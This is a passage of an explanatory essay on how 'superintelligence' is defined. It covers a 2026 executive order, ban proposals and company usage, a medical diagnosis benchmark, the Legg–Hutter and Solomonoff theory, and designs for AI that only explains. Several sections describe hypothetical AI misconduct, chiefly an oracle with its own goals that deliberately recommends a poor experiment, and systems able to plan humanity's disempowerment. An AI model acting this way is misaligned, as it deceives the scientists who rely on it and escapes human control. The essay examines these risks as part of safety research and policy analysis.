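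Some critics think the new name is mainly for publicity. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called it "just marketing" in remarks quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, and noted that AI developers benefit from grand names for their products. The way Trump chose the name gives this view some support. Ten days before he signed the order, he asked his followers to pick from "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence. None of these is an established technical term, so he probably was not looking for a more precise name.

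A more serious objection is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as a rebrand that uses "an existing term of art". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) objects that even the latest models are nowhere near what scientists mean by the word. How near they are is open to dispute, particularly as models improve so quickly, but the objection holds either way, because the café's program would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense even if the best model of 2026 were.

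The loss of the technical term makes it harder for people who worry about AI to give clear warnings. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy group Evitable, uses "superintelligence" for AI that is vastly superhuman and therefore very hard or impossible to control, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'*. A federal official warning about such a machine would now have to use another word, or explain that the warning was about "superintelligence" and not "Super Intelligence". Spelling distinguishes the two terms in a written report but not at a hearing, where they sound the same.

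Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached superintelligence or was close to it. The name would then still depend on what a system can do, although people would argue about how close it had to be.

### Statements and bills with a stricter meaning

The new name is too broad to specify who must do what, because the companies deploying Super Intelligence would include even the café. On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord has the new name in its title, but its safeguards, which include outside audits and a board committee, are for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models".

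A call to ban superintelligence depends even more on the definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, reproduced in the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

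The statement defines superintelligence in its preamble, not in its operative sentence. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by thezvi, a blogger who signed the statement, reproduces the preamble, which describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's meaning. "All humans" rules out a system that beats only the average person, and "essentially all" rules out specialists such as AlphaFold. A machine that analysed data better than anyone would also fall outside the ban if it were ordinary at other tasks, such as negotiation. The preamble welcomes innovative AI tools for health and prosperity, so reading "superintelligence" in the federal sense would make the statement a call to ban the tools it welcomes.

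The definition would be hard to enforce as it stands. It describes a finished system, but under a ban on development, a company would need to know when to stop before anyone had tested the result. The statement is not a law, so it did not need an enforceable definition.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stronger bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, according to the Sanders office's press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

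*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two ways for a system to qualify as superintelligence. It could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or it could have "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". A system that developers could easily modify to reach the first threshold would also count, so the definition partly covers unfinished models.

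The first threshold is much lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It is closer to AGI, and perhaps below it, because a system would only have to match people across a broad range of tasks. The summary does not specify which people. If the comparison is with a typical adult, some current models probably qualify already, and the permanent ban would apply to them immediately.

Whether a data-analysing system qualifies could depend on the word "or" in "domains or tasks". A system that read research papers expertly in dozens of subjects would cover a broad range of domains, even if it could do nothing else. The second threshold does not require breadth, but few systems built only to analyse data could plan and carry out a takeover.

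The table compares what each text would count as superintelligence.

| System | Executive Order 14434 | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders–Casar summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café's pricing program | plausibly | no | no |
| AlphaFold | yes | no | no |
| System that analyses papers as well as experts in many fields, and does nothing else | yes | no | probably |
| AI that matches a typical adult at most mental tasks | yes | no | yes |
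| AI far better than everyone at nearly all mental tasks | yes | yes | yes |

Anyone who broke the Sanders–Casar ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". With penalties like these, developers would need to know whether the ban covers a model, and they can't work that out from the phrase "a broad range". The bill itself may be more exact than the summary.

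### Superintelligence as a company's goal

Some companies have followed Trump's lead. Elon Musk said that SpaceXAI, the AI arm of his company SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the new name does not change the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, ruled out renaming his company but said it already talks a lot about superintelligence and will keep doing so.

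Companies used the word well before the order, usually for something they hoped to build. Meta has used it since June 2025 and now calls its AI team Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, describing an AI that knows its user well and helps that person pursue their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He contrasted this with a centrally directed superintelligence that would automate all valuable work.

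The letter discusses who would control the AI and what they would use it for, but sets no threshold of ability. A very good assistant could do much of what Zuckerberg describes without outperforming anyone at science or strategy. Yet Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has used the word in a much stronger sense. Giella quotes his warning that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". It is difficult to see how such a system could also be everyone's personal assistant unless Meta first solved the problem of controlling it.

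Microsoft prefers the term "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, introduced it in November 2025 to describe very advanced AI that always serves people. He wanted systems that focus on particular problems and stay within limits, rather than an unbounded machine with a high degree of autonomy. The result would largely be a collection of narrow superhuman systems. These restrictions may well make the AI safer, but they also remove most of the generality that separates superintelligence from a chess engine.

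Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call AI companies' definitions "political instruments" because the choice of words affects what investors and regulators ask a company to prove. In their clearest example, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, according to leaked documents, that AGI would require $100 billion in profits. That threshold depends on sales and accounting as much as on intelligence. "Personal" and "humanist" superintelligence have no threshold, so the companies using those terms can't be shown to have missed one.

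### Microsoft's test of "medical superintelligence"

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a "path to medical superintelligence", and it did support this claim with numbers from a test that Harsha Nori and colleagues at the company describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into a step-by-step diagnosis. A doctor or an AI system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests. A language model with access to the full case file revealed each finding only on request. Every test had a price, so the researchers could measure both the accuracy and the cost of each diagnosis.

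Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One of them keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third watches the cost. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the system got 85.5% of the cases right at its most accurate setting. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with between 5 and 20 years of experience, averaged 20%.

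At a cheaper setting, the system was right about 80% of the time and spent about $2,400 per case, while the doctors spent nearly $3,000. The o3 model without the panel was right 79% of the time but spent about $7,850. So at that setting the panel mainly saved money, and most of the diagnostic skill came from a model that anyone could use.

The main objection is that the comparison was unfair to the doctors. They could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, as they normally would with a baffling patient. They were also generalists, who in practice would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Their score of 20% is therefore a poor estimate of what human medicine can do. Under Google DeepMind's standard, they would have had computers and thousands of colleagues.

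The choice of cases also limits what the test can prove. The illnesses were rare and puzzling, and every patient was ill, so the results do not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. The researchers could mark the answers only because human doctors had already worked them out. Even a perfect score would show only that a machine can reach diagnoses that people have reached before, perhaps faster and more cheaply. To demonstrate more, the system would have to diagnose patients whom specialists had been unable to diagnose, and later tests or treatment would have to prove it right.

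## The Legg–Hutter measure and whether prediction from data is enough

The formal measure behind Google DeepMind's standard is the Legg–Hutter score, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses this as an equation. The theory around the equation also includes a precise argument that a machine could become generally intelligent by getting very good at predicting data. If the argument is correct, a system that analyses data might be much closer to superintelligence than it looks.

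### The formula

Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. Almost any task fits this pattern. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it was right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. An intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

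The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding over every environment μ in E

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, and π is the agent. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the rewards add up to no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Σ means we add up the results for all the environments.

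K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very low K, because a short program can print "0" a trillion times. An irregular string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

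Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want agents that choose the simpler rule to do better on average, even if they are sometimes wrong.

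The weights make many tasks people care about count for almost nothing. Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to write down. Their weight is then 2^(−1000), a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point, so a perfect record at chess adds virtually nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter accept this, and rank Deep Blue below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, because the crude agent learns a little almost everywhere. Medicine and law would need far longer programs than chess, so they would hardly count either. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing what our senses deliver. *From AGI to ASI* therefore treats the score as a guide to what general intelligence means rather than a literal test, and suggests that one could restrict it to tasks of human interest.

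### A specialist against a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. The specialist is excellent in A and poor elsewhere, while the generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.253** | **0.244** |

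The specialist scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.253. It narrowly beats the generalist because A has so much weight, even though the generalist does better in the other two environments.

Swapping the first two K values, so that A has a K of 3 and B has a K of 2, leaves the generalist's score at 0.244 but lowers the specialist's to 0.166, even though neither agent has changed.

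A swap like this can happen because K depends on the reference machine, the computer or programming language in which we write the programs. If a language has a built-in command for chess, chess is a simple environment in that language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the language changes K by a limited number of bits. That is good enough for most purposes in complexity theory, but it may not be for ranking agents, since a difference of 10 bits can multiply a weight by about 1,000.

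Legg and Hutter expected the choice of reference machine to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was itself simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". The reference machines in their proofs are contrived, and nobody would choose one in good faith, but nobody has found a principled rule for excluding them. The score was a promising answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there is no principled way to weight different tasks, but it moves the arbitrary choice from the task weights to the reference machine.

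The score is also hard to use in practice because no program can calculate K in general. One could estimate the score by testing an agent in a large random sample of simulated environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test is not straightforward.

### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, used the same weights in the 1960s to describe ideal prediction. Solomonoff induction begins with every program that might be producing the data and gives each a starting probability that halves with every extra bit of length. As data come in, programs that predicted them badly lose probability. The forecast for the next item is the average of all the programs' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

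In the number sequence above, suppose the rule "add two" takes 10 bits and the longer formula takes 30. The simple rule is initially 2^20, or about a million, times more probable. Both rules fit 2, 4, 6, 8, so the ratio stays the same and 10 is by far the most probable next number. If the next number is 58, the simple rule is eliminated and the longer formula becomes a serious candidate.

If a program is generating the data, this method's total prediction error stays below a limit proportional to the length of that program, however long the data continue. This limit holds even without advance information about the kind of data. Using a different reference machine raises the limit only by a constant.

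Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning. It considers the actions it could take now and later, predicts the observations and rewards that would follow, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. An agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down afterwards. An agent that predicted all of this but always chose the best immediate reward would never climb.

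AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score if it and the score use the same reference machine. No agent does better on average across environments, though a foolish agent may get lucky and beat it in any one of them.

A bad reference machine harms AIXI more than it harms the predictor. Leike and Hutter describe one that assigns high probability to a world that carries on as usual while the agent follows a fixed routine, but never rewards it again if it departs from that routine. AIXI will follow the routine as long as the reward is reasonably high, so it will never discover that departing wouldn't end its rewards. A predictor using the same reference machine would soon recover, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. Hutter once described AIXI as "parameterless", in a summary reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), but the reference machine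 is in effect an important parameter.

### The argument from prediction to intelligence

The argument that analysing enough data leads to general intelligence begins with the link between prediction and compression. Suppose we want to store a text in as few bits as possible, using a model that predicts each next word. We need about one bit for a word the model gave a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits for a word it gave 1/1,024. Better predictions therefore make the file smaller. Developers train language models by minimising this total number of bits, which they call log loss.

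Compressing data in turn requires finding structure in it. A table of the planets' positions over a century is long, but someone who knows the laws of motion can replace it with a few starting positions and a short calculation. A system that has to compress all kinds of data should therefore discover grammar, arithmetic, physics and whatever else makes the data more predictable. Solomonoff induction takes this idea to its limit.

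The last step in the argument is that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, approximates the ideal. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a model trained to predict data generated by many randomly drawn tasks. If the model reached the lowest possible loss, its predictions would be a weighted average over all the tasks, with more weight on those that better fit the data it had seen. If simpler tasks were also drawn more often, in the right proportions, the model would be Solomonoff's predictor. *From AGI to ASI* adds that developers could then supply the planning with separate software, and concludes that current methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. It also calls these arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

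There is some good evidence for the link. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model, which would outweigh the reduction in file size for any modest collection of files, so they are evidence of predictive skill rather than of a practical way to save space. Research summarised in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) has also found that language models that compress text better tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

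But Mazor and colleagues also prove that prediction and compression are not quite the same. A good next-word predictor is equivalent to a good compressor that preserves the alphabetical order of files. Other compressors may not help with prediction if, as most cryptographers believe, some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Suppose a record lists the product of two huge primes, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor can store only the primes and multiply them to recover the product. A predictor working from left to right gets the product first and would have to factorise it to predict the primes. So a system can capture all the structure in its data and still be unable to use it to answer a particular question.

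Legg and Hutter raised a similar doubt in *Universal Intelligence* in 2007, when compression tests for AI were already popular with some researchers. They thought it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI.

### Falling short of the ideal

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because that would require determining which programs will eventually produce output and which will run forever, and no general method can do this (the halting problem). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains why any predictor that a computer can run will fail on some sequence. A program can run the predictor and always output the opposite of its forecast. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets every term wrong.

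AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even an endless series of improving calculations would not settle on its choices. They also find a version whose choices can be approached this way and whose results come within any chosen margin of the best. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimal properties.

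Machines cannot do Solomonoff induction, but neither can people, and Google DeepMind's standard requires a machine to beat people, not to reach the theoretical limit. The limitation is therefore less damaging than it sounds, and how an imperfect predictor fails matters more.

Li and Teng consider a model that training leaves a small distance η short of the ideal, measured in bits of log loss. Averaged over all tasks, the extra error is also small, roughly η, but in a single task of complexity K it can be as large as η × 2^K. With an η of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.3 for a task with a K of 5 and about 10,000 for one with a K of 20. A model can therefore have an excellent average score and fail badly on rare, complicated tasks, because training hardly penalises it for those failures. This is a concern for a system that is supposed to produce insights, since discoveries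 often concern things that are rare in the existing data. Li and Teng's theory also supports giving the model extra training data from the rare tasks that matter most, which works best when someone already knows which tasks those are.

### Acting on predictions

Legg and Hutter thought a test of intelligence should involve acting, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". An answer to a question can count as an action, so a data-analysing system can have a Legg–Hutter score. Unless it could plan, it would earn little reward in environments that require a long series of choices. Some researchers would deliberately leave out planning and build a system that only explains. It is uncertain how much more work planning would take. *From AGI to ASI* cites research suggesting that the predictor in AIXI could in principle do most of the computation.

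Planning also makes the predictor's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a model is trained on hospital records in which doctors almost never gave children a high dose of a certain drug. Training barely constrains what the model predicts for such a dose, so its forecast could be far too optimistic. Someone who only wants forecasts for ordinary patients may never notice, but a planner that searches for the treatment with the best forecast will tend to find this kind of error. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses the problem mathematically and finds that the rarity of the task and the rarity of the action can multiply each other. The damage is limited if the planner seldom chooses actions that the data cover poorly. A system that only recommends treatments has the same problem, because it also has to pick the option with the best forecast.

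Even unlimited data of the same kind would leave some questions open. Suppose 10% of patients on a drug develop kidney trouble, compared with 2% of other patients. The drug may damage kidneys, or doctors may mostly prescribe it to people who already have early kidney disease that the records do not mention. A perfect predictor would make the same forecasts in both cases, and another million records would only make the two percentages more exact. But if doctors stopped prescribing the drug, the rate among the patients who would have received it would fall to 2% in the first case and stay at 10% in the second. *From AGI to ASI* makes the general point that watching others act can be "causally insufficient" for learning to make decisions.

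Occam's razor does not help here. Solomonoff's predictor would favour whichever explanation took fewer bits to write, but an explanation's length is unrelated to the patients' kidneys. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which covers missing data in prediction and treatment choice, supports Legg and Hutter's idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

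A system that only reads can still learn a great deal about causes from experiments that other people have run, and from accidents that have similar effects. Its data may include reports of clinical trials, in which researchers chose at random who got the drug. A shortage that forced doctors to stop prescribing the drug for a month would be nearly as informative. For a cause that nobody has tested, the system may need someone to run an experiment.

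### Whether machines would form concepts

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has given a reason to doubt the compression argument's assumption that a good predictor will find deep structure. In *Living Together* (2017), he attributes the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence to how much each can communicate compared with how much it can compute. People can think about far more than they can say. *From AGI to ASI* describes a later version of the argument, in which this bottleneck forces us to form simple, deep models of the world and of one another, since we could not otherwise plan together or make ourselves understood. A machine that can exchange data very quickly may never need such abstractions, and may not develop them.

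As *From AGI to ASI* replies, models trained on human writing do seem able to understand and reason with human abstractions, though it is unclear whether that is enough. Limited capacity can also force a mind to simplify, as a slow connection to the world does. A model too small to memorise its training data has to find regularities in it, however fast the data arrive. But those regularities might be very unlike human concepts. Lawrence's argument is therefore a better reason to expect that people will struggle to follow a machine's reasoning than to expect that the machine will predict badly. That difficulty still matters for insight, which has to change what an informed person believes.

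A stronger claim is the Abstraction Barrier, the conjecture that models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data. *From AGI to ASI* supports it with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

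That is probably true, but no person could have done it from those texts either, because physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements. A fairer test would let the model request observations and build on its own earlier results, or give it a smaller task, such as deriving Newton's laws from tables of planetary positions. The thought experiment is better evidence that old text is not enough than that a machine cannot form concepts.

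Alexander Lerchner, who formulated the conjecture, also defends it philosophically, arguing that computation only manipulates symbols and that only an agent with experiences can connect new symbols to physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) finds much of his reasoning in earlier work, including John Searle's critique of strong AI, and presents it mainly as an argument that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. Even if that is right, it does not follow that discovery requires consciousness. Without experiencing anything, a program could come up with a new quantity that makes its data easier to predict, and physicists could then check whether the quantity was useful.

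AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it reached superhuman play by learning from its own games instead of human ones. But board games, unlike laboratory research, have exact rules and give a clear result within minutes. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that learning by interacting with the world might remove the barrier, and that large groups of AIs might far exceed human abilities even if the barrier remains for each member.

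### Anderson's "end of theory"

In his June 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued that large amounts of data would make new concepts unnecessary. He claimed that scientists could stop proposing and testing models because, with so much data, "correlation is enough". His main commercial example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links and translated languages without any theory of what the words meant. His main scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and discovered thousands of previously unknown species of bacteria.

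Scientists were mostly unimpressed. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from a technology policy centre, called the essay a "new low point" for the magazine. In *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll gave a more concrete objection, which was that the Large Hadron Collider would produce about 10 petabytes of data per second but store only about 15 petabytes per year, equal to a second and a half of output. Collisions have to be kept or discarded almost instantly, and physicists need some idea of what an interesting one would look like to make that choice, so theory shapes the data before anyone can analyse them.

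Anderson had a point about prediction. A post on the chemistry blog chem-bla-ics, also called *The End of Theory* (2008), partly agreed with him. Chemists use a technique called NMR to learn how the atoms in a molecule are arranged, and they often predict the signal from a carbon atom by looking up atoms with similar neighbours instead of deriving it from theory. Language models have since provided even better evidence for Anderson, because they translate very well without anyone having written down the rules of grammar for them. However, training still builds a model, with billions of internal numbers, so only the theory written by people became unnecessary.

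Venter's bacteria are a weaker example than they seem. As Anderson admitted, Venter could say almost nothing about what his species looked like or how they lived. He knew they were species only because genetics had shown that an unfamiliar DNA sequence is a sign of an unfamiliar organism. The finding was true, new and important enough to count as an insight, so an insight does not have to include an explanation. But someone who wanted to use or kill one of the bacteria would still have to find out how it worked.

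## Proposals for a superintelligence that explains but does not act

Several researchers have proposed building AI that works out answers and leaves people to act on them. Their main motive is safety, since a powerful machine that pursued the wrong goals could do enormous damage. The proposals also bear on what superintelligence means, because some definitions exclude a mind that only explains, however much it understood.

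Suppose a system has read all published cancer research. When scientists ask it what to do next, it names the experiment that would teach them the most and explains why. It has no laboratory and no money, so the experiment happens only if the scientists run it. Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyses datasets, already does part of this job.

### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for "tool AI". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised a charity that wanted to give a very powerful AI carefully designed goals, and asked why the AI needed goals at all.

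Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver ignore it. Both a tool and an agent begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it and its likely consequences. In the cancer example, an agent would order the cells and book the laboratory, whereas a tool would print a page of advice. Karnofsky thought that if programmers could write the calculation as a separate step, they could leave out the instruction to carry out the action.

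Some people objected that a tool would need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool could treat its existing data as fixed, perhaps with a few safe ways of looking things up. If more data would help, it could explain what to collect and why, as the cancer system does when it names an experiment. As people learned which recommendations they could trust, they could drop some of the human checks, one field at a time.

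Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) describes a similar idea, an Oracle AI, which does not act in the world except by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. LessWrong's wiki entry *oracle ai* credits Bostrom with the name and describes an oracle as a superintelligent system, so by its usage a system that only answers questions can be superintelligent.

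Karnofsky distinguished his tools from oracles. The discussions of oracles he had seen assumed an AI with goals of its own, which people either confined or designed to want to answer helpfully. If the cancer system were that kind of oracle, it might deliberately recommend a poor experiment because the result suited its goals, whereas a tool could do so only by mistake.

### Yudkowsky's objections to tool AI

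Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a tool is much harder to build safely than it sounds. A general planner cannot check every possible plan, so its answer depends partly on which plans its methods happen to find. To find good plans for very hard problems, it might have to do original research and write its own programs. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and computing to prove that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's cube, and planning cancer research is a much less clearly defined problem.

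Displaying the answer is difficult too. If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined an oracle that offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even though nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand. But then the machine would have to predict how people would react to different explanations and choose one accordingly, which could go badly wrong. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

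Even an honest explanation has to leave things out, because every plan has too many effects to list. A machine can pick out the important ones only if it has information about what people care about. Yudkowsky's example was a plan that would rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house but destroy her music collection. Similarly, a cancer research system's explanation might omit that the experiment it proposes would use up the last samples from a rare tumour.

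These objections are weaker when the system suggests an experiment than when it suggests a cure. If scientists can make a protein and see how it folds, they do not have to trust the system's reasoning about it. They would still have to trust that there was no better experiment to run, which is difficult to check, but a mistake there would usually waste time and money rather than kill people. Dangerous experiments, such as ones that modify a virus, need more caution.

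Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, using AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, as a test case. Karnofsky suggested a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's predictions come from a vast mixture of programs that need not represent the world in human terms, so there might be nothing readable to print. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its developers built a display that people understand.

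They mainly disagreed about whether a general AI would be enough like ordinary software for the same approach to work. Language models have since made it easy to get an explanation in plain words, but it is still hard to know whether the explanation matches the calculation that produced the answer. So neither was clearly right.

### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the assumption that superintelligence would be a single mind. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. Together they could do almost any intellectual work at a superhuman level, including developing new services.

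Under Drexler's proposal, cancer research might use one service to search papers, another to propose theories and another to rank experiments. Each would finish its task and stop, and none would need a long-term goal of curing cancer. A further service could run the experiments in an automated laboratory. The proposal therefore allows action, unlike Karnofsky's, but removes the need for one general agent that decides what all the services are for.

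Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires a single intellect and Google DeepMind's 2026 definition does not, so whether this collection would qualify depends on the definition used. People could turn the services into an agent by adding a program that assigns them tasks in pursuit of a goal. Drexler accepted that people could build general agents, but argued that getting the benefits of superintelligence would not require it.

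### How Scientist AI would form theories and answer questions

The most detailed proposal for a system that only explains is Scientist AI, described by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

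Suppose a drug has stopped working on some patients' tumours. The world model would generate several theories, such as that the cancer cells have started to pump the drug out, or that a mutation has changed the shape of the protein the drug attacks. The model would weight each theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated, as in Solomonoff induction. Say the pump theory ends up with 60% and the mutation theory with 40%.

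The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Suppose we ask whether a second drug, which blocks the pump, would shrink the tumours. The pump theory gives this an 80% chance and the mutation theory gives it 10%. The machine averages them by weight:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 80%. Ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence, because a model may settle on one theory when others fit the data just as well. Averaging takes the less likely theory into account, which matters most when that theory predicts harm.

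There would be too many theories to add up one by one, so the inference machine would be a neural network trained to approximate the average. Much of its training data could come from the world model, which can generate unlimited imaginary cases. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code even though playing it well takes a large network. They hope that the theories behind real data are similarly compact, and that the system could learn them from far less data than today's language models need. Nobody has shown that the methods work at this scale. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tested them only on short theories in particular fields.

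The design also separates "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". If a paper reports that a drug cures mice, the system can be nearly certain that the paper makes the claim and much less certain that the drug works. The claim could also result from a small sample, a contaminated cell line or an author who wanted a publication. Training a language model only to continue text does less to separate the two, because the model is trained to predict what people would write, including their mistakes.

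### Choosing an experiment without a laboratory

Bengio and colleagues would choose experiments by their expected information gain, which is how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Two equally likely theories leave 1 bit of uncertainty, and the 60–40 split in the cancer example leaves about 0.97 bits.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if cells pump the drug out | Chance if the target has mutated | Expected gain |
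|---|---|---|---|
| Add the drug that blocks the pump | 80% | 10% | 0.38 bits |
| Look for the mutation in the tumour's DNA | 5% | 95% | 0.69 bits |
| See whether the tumour spreads within a month | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The system would recommend looking for the mutation. A positive result would raise the probability of the mutation theory from 40% to about 93%, and a negative one would lower it to about 3%. The last experiment in the table has the least predictable result, but it would not help us choose between the theories, because both make the same prediction.

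A real system could not score every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate generator to suggest informative ones. To create training data, the system would pick an experiment, suppose that one of its theories was true, and simulate the result. People would then run a real experiment and add the result to the data. This is a plausible way for a machine to guide research without acting, since it would only advise on which experiments to run.

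But the most informative experiment is not always the best one. The pump-blocking drug might help patients immediately, while the DNA test would only tell doctors what to try next. Choosing between them requires weighing knowledge against treatment, cost and risk. A system without preferences of its own can't decide how much each of these matters, so the people asking for the "best" experiment have to decide. The system can then calculate the consequences of their decision.

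### Keeping goals out of the machine

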